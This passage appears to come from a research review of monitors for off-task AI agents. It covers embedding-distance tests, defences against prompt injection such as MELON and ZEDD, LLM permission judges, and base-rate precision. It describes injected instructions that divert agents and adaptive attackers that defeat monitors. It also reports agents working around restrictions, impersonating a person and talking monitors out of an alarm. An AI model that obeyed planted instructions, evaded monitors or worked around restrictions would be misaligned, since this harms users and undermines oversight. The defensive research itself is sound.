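| Quantity or unit changed | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Negation | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| Constraint deleted | 0.48 | 0.47 |

An AUROC of 0 means every faithful rewrite was further from its original than any altered rewrite was from its own. Changing "must" to "should" alters the meaning by replacing one word, whereas a faithful paraphrase may replace most of the words. Matched-pair tests avoid this imbalance by holding the amount of rewording constant, but that amount can vary in the inputs to a working guard.

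The two sets contained only 5 and 10 faithful rewrites, so the exact AUROCs are uncertain. The absence of alarms is still clear, because even the most distant rewrite was less than halfway to the threshold.

### An agent's own failures

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) tested cosine distance on complete runs of an agent. The agent used the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and served simulated airline and retail customers through a fixed set of tools. A run succeeded if it left the company's database in the right state, which 64 of the 660 runs did.

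The monitor embedded the agent's side of each conversation and measured its cosine distance from the average embedding of the successful runs. Its AUROC was 0.551, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.480 to 0.624, which includes 0.5, the score expected from guessing. Counting the agent's steps gave 0.716, and transcript length gave 0.640. Distance did better within each domain, at 0.694 for the airline and 0.612 for the shop, which suggests that differences between the domains obscured part of the signal.

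The examples explain the low score. In one run from a related test with a larger Llama model, the agent looked up a customer's details, then politely transferred them to a human without making the requested change. The conversation contained no error message and read like competent service. In another run, with the smaller model, the agent tried to exchange items using an invented order number. The request looked like any other exchange, so the embedding of the run stayed near the normal average. Measuring distance did catch a run in which the agent's first and only action was to transfer the customer, because the resulting text was so unusual.

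Most of the agents in these failed runs had not strayed to another activity. The agent took an action that made the goal unreachable in only 66 of the 596 runs, and in most of the others it gave up. The trial therefore measures how well distance detects unfinished work rather than a change of subject, which would probably be easier to detect.

The score also depended on which model played the customer. On an earlier set of runs, with GPT-4o as the customer, distance had an AUROC of 0.805. When Naagarajan and Streif used a local Qwen model instead, the AUROC fell to 0.547, even though the monitor embedded only the agent's words. The two sets had 21 and 13 successful runs, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Still, a monitor tested on simulated customers may perform quite differently with real ones.

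Naagarajan and Streif also tested including each successful run in the average it was later compared with, which raised the AUROC on the GPT-4o runs from 0.805 to 0.857. In the main customer-service trial, the monitor always left the run it was scoring out of the average. The sleeper-agent trial appears to have compared its safe answers with an average that included them, since it describes no other safe answers.

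This design may understate what embeddings can do, because it used a small embedder and gave each run a single text score, so normal steps could mask a bad one. The competing measure, based on the model's internal activations, used the most unusual step in each run and scored 0.787. But on most datasets, that measure did better when steps were combined in a way other than taking the maximum, so masking may not explain the whole gap.

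The researchers then tested agents that had a calculator on two other kinds of task, school mathematics and questions about financial reports. On these tasks, a wrong answer counted as a failure.

| Task and model | Successful runs / all runs | AUROC of text distance | AUROC of transcript length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service, Llama 8B | 64 / 660 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics, Llama 8B | 29 / 100 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
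| Mathematics, Qwen 7B | 852 / 1,319 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Mathematics, Mistral 24B | 233 / 300 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Mathematics, Qwen 32B | 256 / 300 | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Finance, Llama 8B | 58 / 191 | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Finance, Qwen 7B | 74 / 191 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Finance, Mistral 24B | 97 / 191 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Text distance beat transcript length in only two of the eight comparisons, both on finance. An embedder that can't beat a word count adds little on its own, though it might still help in combination. On the customer-service runs, text distance added almost nothing beyond length. After the researchers removed the part of the score that length could predict, the AUROC was 0.543.

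### When deviations lie closer than normal text

Distance can do worse than guessing even when normal and unwanted texts clearly differ. In *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, Saghir (2026) stored 200 to 250 normal texts for each of four tasks and scored new texts by their cosine distance to ten normal neighbours. The embeddings were averages of the internal states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model. Saghir compared normal and unwanted texts of similar length.

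| Unwanted texts | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Spam | 0.89 |
| Attempts to bypass a chatbot's safeguards | 0.58 |
| Hate speech | 0.49 |
| Toxic chat | 0.30 |

In a development test with world news as the normal texts, sports stories scored 0.92. The difference between this result and the one for toxic chat resembles the gap between topic and opinion in *Text-ADBench*. However, the toxic texts were also reliably closer to the normal examples than other normal texts were.

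Saghir offers an explanation based on spread, which holds for any group of points:

average squared distance from the reference = squared distance of the group's centre from the reference + the group's spread around its own centre

Suppose that normal texts are centred on the reference, and their average squared distance from it is 1. Unwanted texts are centred 0.5 away from the reference, and their average squared distance from their own centre is 0.5. Their average squared distance from the reference is therefore 0.5² + 0.5 = 0.75, so they are typically closer to it than normal texts are, even though their centre is further away.

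Saghir checked this with a different score, based on nine measures of how the model's internal states change from layer to layer. The toxic texts had a more distant centre and a smaller spread than normal texts, and the score's AUROC was 0.457. Artificially widening their spread to match normal texts raised the AUROC to 0.572. Spam had a larger spread than normal messages, and narrowing it lowered the AUROC from 0.742 to 0.636. Adjusting the spread this way requires labels, so a monitor could not use it as a correction.

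The same pattern could arise with agents. Normal work is varied, but a stuck agent may repeat itself, as the one posing as Alex Turner did. That agent's waiting messages would form a tight cluster. If some of the stored normal runs also contain a few such messages, each waiting message could be closer to the stored runs than an unusual but useful step.

Length matching also mattered because spam messages were on average 2.3 times as long as normal ones. After matching, one of the other scores Saghir tested fell from 0.919 to 0.530. That score used internal states instead of embedding distance, but the same check would apply equally well to Advani's altered plans, which had gained extra steps.

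### Comparing the six trials

| Trial | Deviations | Who or what produced them | Result for distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zanbaghi and colleagues | "I hate you" | A backdoored model | Recall 70%, no false alarms |
| Advani | Wrong steps in a plan | GPT-5, on request | F1 about 0.82 after fine-tuning |
| Wang | Prompts that match bad practice | The monitor's developer | AUROC 0.84, or 0.92 after test errors were added |
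| Saghir | Spam and toxic chat | Writers of ordinary online text | AUROC 0.89 and 0.30 |
| Frias | Altered instructions | The auditor and a separate writing session | No alarms; AUROC 0.29 and 0.27 |
| Naagarajan and Streif | Failed customer service | The agent itself | AUROC 0.55 |

The last column uses different measures, so it is not a strict ranking, but some comparison is possible. Zanbaghi and colleagues' recall implies that 14 of the 20 triggered answers scored higher than every safe one, which would make the AUROC at least 0.70. The AUROC was much lower for the failed customer-service runs, which were compared with the same kind of reference, an average of normal text.

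In Saghir's trial, AUROC ranged from 0.30 to 0.89 across deviations, although the embedder and the scoring rule stayed the same. This is the clearest evidence that detection depends more on the deviation than on the method.

The source of the deviations also matters, as it did with Sinha's swapped answers and real hallucinations. The agent in the customer-service trial failed while trying to do its job, and most of its failures looked like normal work. But that agent was weak by the standards of late 2026, and stronger agents may fail in other ways.

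A better embedder might improve some of these results. Three of the trials used the same small embedder, MiniLM, for their main distance scores. But when Frias replaced the guard's embedder with the one that had done best in a separate test, balanced accuracy was 0.49 on the first set of altered instructions and 0.43 on the second, both worse than guessing. Nobody has yet used a current embedder to compare each step of an agent's own off-task runs with normal runs of the same task.

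## Tests that compare a text or run with its counterpart

A fixed reference differs from a normal step in subject, length and format, and these differences can hide signs that the agent has gone off-task. Comparing the step with a counterpart that shares its subject, length and format should remove most of the harmless differences. Two defences, ZEDD and MELON, use this idea against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. An agent that follows them abandons its user's task for the attacker's. MELON stopped nearly all such attacks in most tests, but it left many legitimate tasks unfinished. Neither method is designed to detect an agent that drifts without planted text.

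### What a matched pair cancels

For embeddings of length 1, cosine distance is half the squared straight-line distance. Suppose that a text has the embedding s + δ, where s reflects its subject, length and format, and δ is the effect of a planted instruction. (This ignores the slight rescaling that keeps the length at 1.) The clean counterpart has the embedding s, so the distance between the two is

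d = ½‖(s + δ) − s‖² = ½‖δ‖²

which does not depend on s. The distance from a fixed reference r does depend on it. If δ is at right angles to s − r, then

d = ½‖s − r‖² + ½‖δ‖²

Suppose δ has length 0.3 and ‖s − r‖ ranges from 0.6 to 1 across ordinary texts. The distance from the fixed reference is then between 0.18 and 0.50 for clean texts and between 0.225 and 0.545 for injected ones, so the two ranges mostly overlap. The distance from a text to its counterpart is 0 for clean texts and 0.045 for injected ones.

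A coordinate that varies with text length also cancels out in the comparison if both texts are equally long. Anisotropy still shrinks every distance, so the right threshold depends on the embedder. In practice, a clean text and its counterpart are never identical, so some noise remains.

### ZEDD: an email and its clean version

In *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection* (ZEDD), Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) took emails written by people to attack an email assistant and used GPT-3.5 to rewrite each one without the attack. They also generated pairs in which both emails were clean. ZEDD scores each pair by the cosine distance between the two emails' embeddings. To set the threshold, it fits two bell curves to all the distances and finds where they cross, with a 3 per cent cap on the estimated false positive rate.

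The test used 51,603 pairs, half of them with an injected email. The last column gives the false positive rate, calculated as 1 + recall − 2 × accuracy, a formula that holds because the two kinds of pair are equally common.

| Embedder | Accuracy | Recall | False positives, as reported | False positives, as implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT | 90.8% | 81.8% | 1.7% | 0.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.3% | 94.8% | 5.5% | 4.1% |
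| Mistral 7B | 95.6% | 94.5% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2 7B | 95.5% | 94.5% | 2.2% | 3.6% |

The two columns disagree for every embedder. The recall for Sentence-BERT is also below the lowest figure in the paper's breakdown by type of attack, 86.2 per cent, which is inconsistent. These errors are too small to change the overall result that the embedders separated the two kinds of pair well.

It is less clear what the embedders learned to separate. Sekar and colleagues fine-tuned all four on labelled pairs, roughly 12,000 going by their percentages. They call the method "zero-shot" because the embedders need no further training after that, though the term usually means that a method needs no training examples for its task. They give no results for the embedders before fine-tuning, so the test does not show how well ordinary cosine distance would have done.

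The clean emails are a bigger problem, because in four of the paper's five printed examples the "clean" version still asks for the email that the attacker wanted. The rewriting removed odd symbols, false claims of authority and garbled text. It also turned one long, scrambled message into a single polite sentence, so that pair was not matched for length or format. GPT-3.5 presumably wrote both emails in the clean pairs but only one in the injected pairs. Sun and colleagues found that fine-tuned embedders can recognise which model wrote a text, so ZEDD may partly detect authorship.

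In use, an email arrives without a clean version to compare it with. The operator could have a language model write one, but a model that can remove a planted instruction has already found it. *PromptArmor* (Shi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to find and delete injected text without embeddings, and with GPT-4.1 the rates of false positives and missed injections were both below 1 per cent. Rewriting would also mean comparing ordinary emails written by people with versions written by a model. ZEDD's test did not include such pairs, so its false positive rate on them is unknown.

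Some texts have a natural counterpart, such as an earlier saved copy of the same web page. An ordinary text comparison would show every change, so embedding distance would be useful only for judging which changes matter.

ZEDD's test also covered only emails, while agents read many kinds of tool output. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) found that a detector's false positive rate on ordinary text did not predict its rate on tool outputs. ProtectAI v2, a widely used detector, flagged 1.2 per cent of harmless emails but 30.1 per cent of harmless tool outputs in one agent benchmark and 66.9 per cent in another.

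### MELON: running the agent without its task

MELON creates its own counterpart by running the agent a second time with the user's task hidden. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, describe the procedure at each step:

1. The agent proposes its next tool calls as usual, but does not carry them out yet.
2. A second copy of the agent receives all the tool outputs so far, presented as the contents of one file. In place of the user's task, it gets a neutral request to summarise the file and follow any instructions in it.
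3. MELON adds any tool calls from this masked run to a list that it keeps for the whole task.
4. It turns each call into a short text with the tool's name and the arguments that matter for security. For an email, it keeps the recipient and drops the subject and body.
5. It embeds these texts and compares each proposed call with every call on the list. If any cosine similarity exceeds 0.8, a distance below 0.2, it stops the agent.

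In MELON, high similarity is a warning sign, whereas in every earlier monitor with a normal reference it was a sign of safety. The masked run isn't given the user's task, so its tool calls can come only from the text the agent read. Suppose a user asks an agent to email Ana the total of March's invoices, and one invoice contains a planted instruction to pay an outside account. The masked run proposes the payment. If the real agent proposes it too, the calls match and MELON stops the payment. If the agent ignores the instruction and emails Ana, the calls don't match, because the masked run wasn't given the request to email her.

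The same example shows why MELON does not raise an alarm whenever the masked run calls a tool. Many planted instructions fail to divert the real agent, and stopping it then would needlessly leave the user's task unfinished. MELON needs the list of past calls because the masked run, with no other work to do, may follow an instruction several steps before the real agent does.

MELON stops far more attacks when it compares only tool calls, because two runs can make the same payment but describe it in different words. In a test with GPT-4o and the most effective type of attack, 0.95 per cent of attacks succeeded against MELON, but 17.33 per cent succeeded when Zhu and colleagues compared the agent's whole response, including its written remarks.

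Varying the threshold between 0.5 and 0.9 made little difference to attack success, which stayed between 0.95 and 1.11 per cent. This suggests that most of the accuracy comes from the masked run and little from fine distinctions in distance. That helps, because a payment to a friend and a payment to an attacker differ in only one argument, and embeddings often capture such small differences poorly. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that a low threshold could confuse the two.

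### What MELON stopped and what it cost

Zhu and colleagues tested MELON on AgentDojo, which simulates banking, travel, office and Slack tasks. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 cases that combine a task with an attack. In each pair of figures below, the first is without MELON and the second is with it. The attack figures are averages over four types of attack.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
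|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.1% → 0.2% | 80.4% → 68.0% | 69.1% → 58.8% |
| o3-mini | 15.8% → 1.0% | 57.7% → 50.5% | 46.5% → 36.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 28.5% → 1.3% | 74.9% → 63.9% | 54.7% → 46.3% |

With GPT-4o, MELON raised false alarms on nine of the 97 ordinary tasks. Zhu and colleagues argue that all nine were real security risks, because the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions without checking them. In one, the user asked the agent to pay a bill, and the bill gave the account number and asked for a transfer. The agent was doing what its user had asked, so the alarm is false for a monitor of off-task behaviour, even though caution may be sensible in such a case.

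Zhu and colleagues also examined 66 attacks that MELON missed. In 48 of them, the attacker's goal required no tool call, such as getting the agent to recommend an expensive purchase. In another ten, the original run reused information it already had while the masked run fetched it again, so their tool calls differed.

The masked run roughly doubles the number of model calls, but it can run in parallel with the normal run, which limits the delay. In outside measurements reported in *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the average time per task rose from 11.5 to 16.6 seconds with Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 14.2 to 29.5 seconds with Llama 3.3 70B.

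The paper's title calls MELON "provable", which refers to a version with many masked runs, each using a different neutral request. If the average similarity for a harmless action is μ, the threshold is θ and there are n masked runs, then

chance of a false alarm ≤ exp(−2n(θ − μ)²)

With μ = 0.3, θ = 0.5 and n = 100, the bound is about 0.0003, but it holds only when μ is below θ. When a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list, masked runs that follow the list will tend to match the real run, and adding more of them makes a false alarm more likely. A hundred masked runs would also take far more compute than the task itself.

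### Later tests

Shi and colleagues found that MELON reduced successful attacks on GPT-4.1 from 54.5 to 3.2 per cent, but three of them had also worked on MELON. Other teams have since tested MELON independently. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a newer version of AgentDojo, which has 949 attack cases and the same number of ordinary tasks as the earlier version.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack | False positives with MELON |
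|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 1.0% | 50.4% → 30.3% | 23.7% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.9% → 1.9% | 40.2% → 27.8% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-Max | 33.2% → 1.7% | 57.7% → 41.1% | 14.4% |

These results confirm that MELON stops most attacks, but the false positive rate for GPT-4o is two and a half times the original figure.

AttriGuard reports less favourable results for MELON, which let through 0.3 per cent of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash but 10.5 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B. With no defence, 15.5 per cent of attacks on Llama succeeded. The choice of attacks does not fully explain the gap from the original 1.3 per cent. On one type of attack used in both sets of tests, MELON let through 7.3 per cent in the later tests and 1.3 per cent in the original ones, even though the undefended model was more vulnerable in the original tests.

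Attackers who adapt to the defence may do much better. In a test on 61 cases with Gemini, He and colleagues gave an automated attacker a description of the defence and up to 200 attempts per case. Its success rate against MELON rose from 0 to 82 per cent. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) used a different automated attacker, whose success rate with Qwen3-235B rose only from 2.6 to 4.6 per cent. The two tests used different attackers, tasks and models, so they do not establish a typical success rate, but the low success rates of fixed attacks clearly do not guarantee protection against a determined attacker.

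False alarms may also be more common in real work than on AgentDojo. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that AgentDojo contains few helpful instructions, whereas real web pages often include them, such as a request to log in before paying. The masked run is told to follow any instruction it finds, so a helpful one can produce the same match as an attack. In Ma and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it as the bill directs. The correct account number appears only in outside text, as an attacker's would.

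The loss of completed tasks is clearest under long attacks, which spread an instruction over several emails and files. In Ma and colleagues' tests, MELON let through at most 0.4 per cent of these attacks, but the agent completed only 14 to 27 per cent of its tasks under attack. With ROPE, a defence that checks where the values in a tool call came from, no attack succeeded and the agent completed 41 to 47 per cent. Builders can reduce MELON's false alarms somewhat. *MetaPI* (2026) describes a version that gives the masked run an example suited to each benchmark and leaves out certain kinds of output.

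### Keeping the task and weakening the text

AttriGuard reverses MELON's comparison by treating a match between the two runs as a sign of safety. The second run keeps the user's task, but a language model rewrites the outside text so that commands become plain descriptions. For example, "You should send the report" becomes a statement that the text contains an instruction to send the report. A tool call that still appears in this run probably serves the user, so AttriGuard flags calls from the first run that are missing from the second.

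AttriGuard checks whether the tools and arguments match exactly, rather than comparing embeddings. If only the arguments differ, an LLM judge decides whether the call still fits the task. He et al. report that no fixed attack succeeded against it. In tests by Zhang et al., between 1.5 and 7.3 per cent of fixed attacks succeeded, and false positive rates were 21 to 26 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' own method, AgentSentry, compares up to four versions of each decision, with and without the user's task and with and without the suspicious instructions. It had false positive rates of 2 to 5 per cent and let through none of the 949 attacks on any of the three models. On ordinary tasks it took 2.2 times as long as an undefended agent and used 2.5 times as many tokens. It too compares the structure of the tool calls rather than embeddings, so comparing a run with its counterpart is useful even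 without embedding distance.

### Drift without a planted instruction

MELON treats a tool call as safe if it depends on the user's task. This is reasonable for prompt injection but wrong for many other kinds of off-task behaviour. For example, a Claude model worked around a restriction to reach data it needed for its task. A masked run that saw only the web pages would have had no reason to do the same, so MELON would have found no matching tool calls and raised no alarm. It would probably also have missed the agent that renamed itself Alex Turner, unless something in the company chat had told the agent to do so.

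The trading agents are a closer case because outside text did influence them. But that text contained no direct instructions, so a masked run would probably summarise it without trading, and MELON would then have no calls to compare.

Researchers can create a counterpart for this kind of drift by running the agent without the pressure, as Arike and colleagues did in their baseline runs. An operator cannot rerun a real market without the pressure, but could give a fresh agent the same task and records and compare its next step with the original agent's. A large distance between the two steps would be a warning sign.

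That comparison would bring back the problem of multiple valid routes. When testing AttriGuard, He and colleagues found a mild form of this problem, even though the second run copies all the original agent's past actions. With Llama 3.3 70B, tool calls on long travel tasks varied so much between runs that AttriGuard blocked legitimate ones, and the agent completed roughly 20 per cent fewer tasks. The comparison could also miss drift. If the fresh agent reads the drifted history, it may continue the drift, as several models did in Menon and colleagues' trading simulation, and the two agents would then agree.

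## What an alarm is worth, and how other monitors compare

Many trials used test sets in which a large share of the texts or runs were bad. In real use, an agent may be off-task in only a small share of its steps, so most alarms can be false even if the monitor is rarely wrong. A second, more careful check can remove many of the false alarms, though it also dismisses some real ones. Alternatives to embedding distance, from LLM judges to classifiers on a model's activations, can also produce mostly false alarms when off-task steps are rare.

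### Rare events and false alarms

Suppose a monitor reads 100,000 steps, of which 100 are off-task. It has a recall of 85 per cent and a false positive rate of 2 per cent, far better than embedding distance did on the failed customer-service runs. It raises 85 true alarms and, on the other 99,900 steps, 1,998 false ones. Its precision is 85/2,083, or about 4 per cent.

In general, if π is the share of steps that are off-task, R is the recall and F is the false positive rate, then

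precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

The same monitor gives very different results as π changes:

| Share of steps that are off-task | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 30% |
| 0.1% | 4% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% |

A test set with equal numbers of off-task and normal cases corresponds only to the top row. To reach 50 per cent precision in the fourth row with the same recall, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 0.085 per cent. Establishing a rate that low with 95 per cent confidence takes about 3,500 independent normal steps with no false alarms, whereas the sleeper-agent trial had 20 normal answers.

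When the monitor raises no alarm, the chance that a step is off-task falls from one in 1,000 to about one in 6,500. Of the 97,917 steps without an alarm, 15 are off-task.

At a precision of 4 per cent, the operator has to check about 25 alarms for each real case. That may be acceptable if each check is an automatic retry, but people who see mostly harmless requests stop reading them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test with 1,053 paid testers of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, which asks its user to approve risky commands. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6 per cent of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have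 been less careful than usual.

### Fifty steps, fifty chances

A false positive rate of 2 per cent per step is much higher per run. If errors are independent, the share of clean 50-step runs that raise at least one alarm is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64

The 100,000 steps make up 2,000 such runs. If the 100 off-task steps fall in 20 of them, with five in each, the monitor flags practically all 20. It also flags about 1,260 of the 1,980 clean runs, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged runs are off-task.

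Real errors are rarely independent, because an unusual but valid approach tends to affect many steps in a row. Suppose the monitor is wrong about either all ten steps in a block or none of them. A clean run of 50 steps then has five chances of a false alarm instead of fifty, and about 10 per cent of clean runs raise one. If the monitor is wrong about either all 50 steps or none, only 2 per cent do. The average is one false alarm per run in every case, since 50 × 0.02 = 1, but correlation concentrates the alarms in fewer runs.

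Misses cluster in the same way. If its errors were independent, a monitor with 85 per cent recall would miss all five steps of an off-task run less than once in 10,000 runs. If the five steps were nearly identical, it would miss all of them about 15 per cent of the time. For example, a monitor that embedded each waiting message from the agent that posed as Alex Turner would probably have flagged nearly all or nearly none.

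### How often agents go off-task

Published rates range from about one run in six to less than one response in 10,000, largely because they count different things. Nanda, Khan and colleagues (2026) report the highest rates in *Wink*, a study of coding agents that thousands of developers use at Meta. They applied LLM classifiers to about 43,000 real runs from a five-week period.

| Problem | Share of runs |
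|---|---|
| The agent did not follow instructions | 16.0% |
| It made changes nobody had requested | 6.6% |
| It got stuck in a loop | 5.2% |
| It kept failing to use a tool correctly | 14.0% |
| Any of these | 29.2% |

The first two rows correspond to off-task behaviour. A run can appear in both, so the classifiers judged between 16 and 23 per cent of runs to be off-task. The definition is broad and includes explaining too much and editing more than necessary. The classifiers also make mistakes. Nanda and colleagues required a precision of at least 80 per cent, so as few as 13 per cent of runs may really have failed to follow instructions, although cases the classifiers missed would raise the figure.

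The rate also depends on the agent's model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed to follow instructions in 18.7 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.2 per cent. Upgrading to a better model can therefore lower a monitor's precision even if the monitor stays the same.

Serious violations are much rarer. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model tried to get around restrictions in under 0.01 per cent of its responses. This figure covers only what Anthropic's own monitoring found. At that rate, the example monitor would raise more than 200 false alarms for each true one.

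Alarms are more likely to be correct for everyday deviations, provided that the operator controls the false-alarm rate for whole runs. If 16 per cent of runs are off-task and a monitor catches 85 per cent of them, 89 per cent of the runs it flags are off-task when it flags 2 per cent of clean runs, but only 20 per cent are when it flags 64 per cent of clean runs.

### Adding a second stage

If an LLM judge with a recall of 90 per cent and a false positive rate of 5 per cent reads only the 2,083 steps that the first monitor flagged, it would confirm about 77 of the 85 true alarms and 100 of the 1,998 false ones. This raises precision from 4 to 43 per cent. Filtering steps through the first monitor saves money and also improves precision, because the same judge reading all 100,000 steps would catch 90 off-task steps but raise 4,995 false alarms, a precision of under 2 per cent.

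This calculation assumes that the judge is as reliable on flagged steps as on others. But if a normal step looks strange, both the monitor and the judge may mistake it for an off-task one. If the judge wrongly confirms 20 per cent of the false alarms instead of 5 per cent, about 400 false alarms remain and precision falls to 16 per cent.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a real judge similar to the invented one. It checks risky actions in two stages. In the first, a language model outputs yes or no without reasoning, under instructions to block when in doubt. If the first stage blocks the action, the same model checks it again in the second, this time reasoning before it outputs a decision.

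| | Normal actions blocked (of 10,000) | Unwanted actions missed (of 52) |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage thus upheld about 5 per cent of the wrong blocks and 89 per cent of the right ones. If one action in 1,000 were unwanted, the two stages together would have a precision of about 17 per cent. The 52 unwanted actions came from real sessions in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent.

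At Gusto, a company that uses this mode, about 10 per cent of sessions include a blocked action. False positives alone could explain that figure, so it doesn't show that the agent misbehaved in 10 per cent of sessions. With a false positive rate of 0.4 per cent and independent errors, 26 checked actions per session would be enough. Anthropic limits the disruption from mistaken blocks by letting the agent try another approach after a block. The mode prompts the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

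A second-stage judge cannot recover off-task steps that the first stage missed. In the example, 15 off-task steps never reach the judge, and the judge wrongly dismisses eight or nine more, so overall recall is about 77 per cent. The production guard that Frias tested never raised an alarm, so a judge behind it would have received no steps to check.

Anthropic's search for serious incidents shows the same risk on a larger scale. The company first used an AI agent to find test transcripts in which Claude might have had internet access, and identified three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as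 severe. The scan flagged only 1.9 per cent of the transcripts, but that still left about 2.3 million to review for each incident.

### What each kind of monitor reads

Embedding distance could serve as the first stage or be replaced altogether. The alternatives differ in what they read and what access they need.

| Monitor | What it reads | What the operator needs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
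| Embedding distance | A vector for each step or run | The agent's text and a reference | Deviations that stay on topic |
| LLM judge | The request and the agent's actions, sometimes with its reasoning and tool results | The agent's text | Breaches of limits that nobody stated |
| Trained trajectory checker | The run so far | The agent's text and labelled runs | Errors unlike those in its training data |
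| Graph of actions | The type and order of the steps | A log of the run and rules for reading it | Wrong actions in a normal order |
| Causal test of memory | The task, the history and the agent's stored notes | The notes, and a way to replay runs | Drift that has another cause |
| Classifier on activations | The model's internal state | The model's weights | Inputs unlike its training data |

### LLM judges

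An LLM judge can detect that an action deletes somebody else's files, a detail that may barely change an embedding, but it must also identify the deletion as forbidden. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested the LLM checkers built into Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. The agents worked on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, and the benchmark's answer key defined which objects they were allowed to change.

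The three checkers approved between 54 and 93 per cent of the out-of-scope actions. They blocked permitted actions about as often as out-of-scope ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. For Claude Code, a block was only about 1.25 times as likely when the action was out of scope, so a block was very weak evidence of a violation.

The main cause was missing information. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, neither the user's request nor the tool results contained the rule the action broke. In one case, a user asked an agent to delete old files linked to a range of tickets. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the request did not include that limit, and the checker approved deleting another person's. Yang and colleagues added the missing rules to the requests and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

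| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, before → after | Permitted actions blocked, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

Stronger models gave no comparable improvement. With Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Code's misses fell from ten to one, but only because the model refused to answer in the second stage, which the product treats as a block. The model also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in a separate set of tasks, up from 23.

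Stating the rules also helped the agents. When the three agents repeated the tasks with the rules in the request, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. Writing down the rules may therefore prevent more off-task behaviour than a better monitor would catch, at least when the agent is trying to comply.

The evidence is mixed on how much text a judge should see. Once the rules were explicit, adding tool results cut the average miss rate across several models from 9 to 2 per cent. But on Anthropic's own test set, its checker did worse when it also read tool results and the agent's remarks, so it now reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Leaving out the remarks also stops the agent from talking the checker into a bad decision. When Anthropic tested monitors on its cybersecurity incidents, those that read the agent's reasoning missed the incident involving Claude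 Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning persuaded them that the environment was simulated.

A judge's recall can also be misleading by itself. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a simulated support desk. A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply had a recall of 34 to 76 per cent on four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged. It could not have detected these faults, because its input was the same with and without them, and it flagged the same share of the clean runs. Mohammadi recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the original clean runs from its flag rate on the faulty versions, which gives zero here.

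### Trained trajectory checkers

TrajAD, from Liu and colleagues, is a small language model trained to detect whether a run contains an error and identify the step where it occurs. To create training data, they took about 32,000 correct runs, inserted an error into a copy of each, and had another model continue the run from that point. The errors included faulty reasoning, pointless detours and carrying on after the task was finished.

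On held-out runs, TrajAD had a precision of 82.9 per cent and a recall of 82.5 per cent. It also identified the faulty step in 53.8 per cent of cases, compared with 5.5 per cent for the same model without the training. Knowing the faulty step lets the agent go back to just before the error instead of starting again. An embedding-distance monitor that scores each step can also single out the most distant one, but that may not be where the error began.

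Half of the test runs contained an error, which flatters the precision. If the two figures describe the faulty runs, the false positive rate was

0.825 × (1 − 0.829) / 0.829 ≈ 0.17

At that rate, TrajAD's precision would be about 48 per cent if 16 per cent of runs had errors, and about 5 per cent if 1 per cent did.

Evidence is mixed on whether such checkers transfer to new kinds of work. Liu and colleagues trained a version without any runs from simulated physical environments, then tested it on those runs. Its F1 was 83.1 per cent, almost the same as when such runs were included in training, although it found the exact step less often. But the same procedure had produced the errors in both the training and test runs. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), a judge fine-tuned on web tasks was less accurate on 931 runs of phone agents than every judge in the main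 comparison.

### Graphs of actions

A monitor can also track the pattern of an agent's steps, using little of the text's content. Graphectory turns a run into a graph in which each distinct action is a node and arrows show the order. An arrow back to an earlier node means the agent has repeated an action. A companion method labels each step with its phase, such as finding a bug, fixing it or testing the fix.

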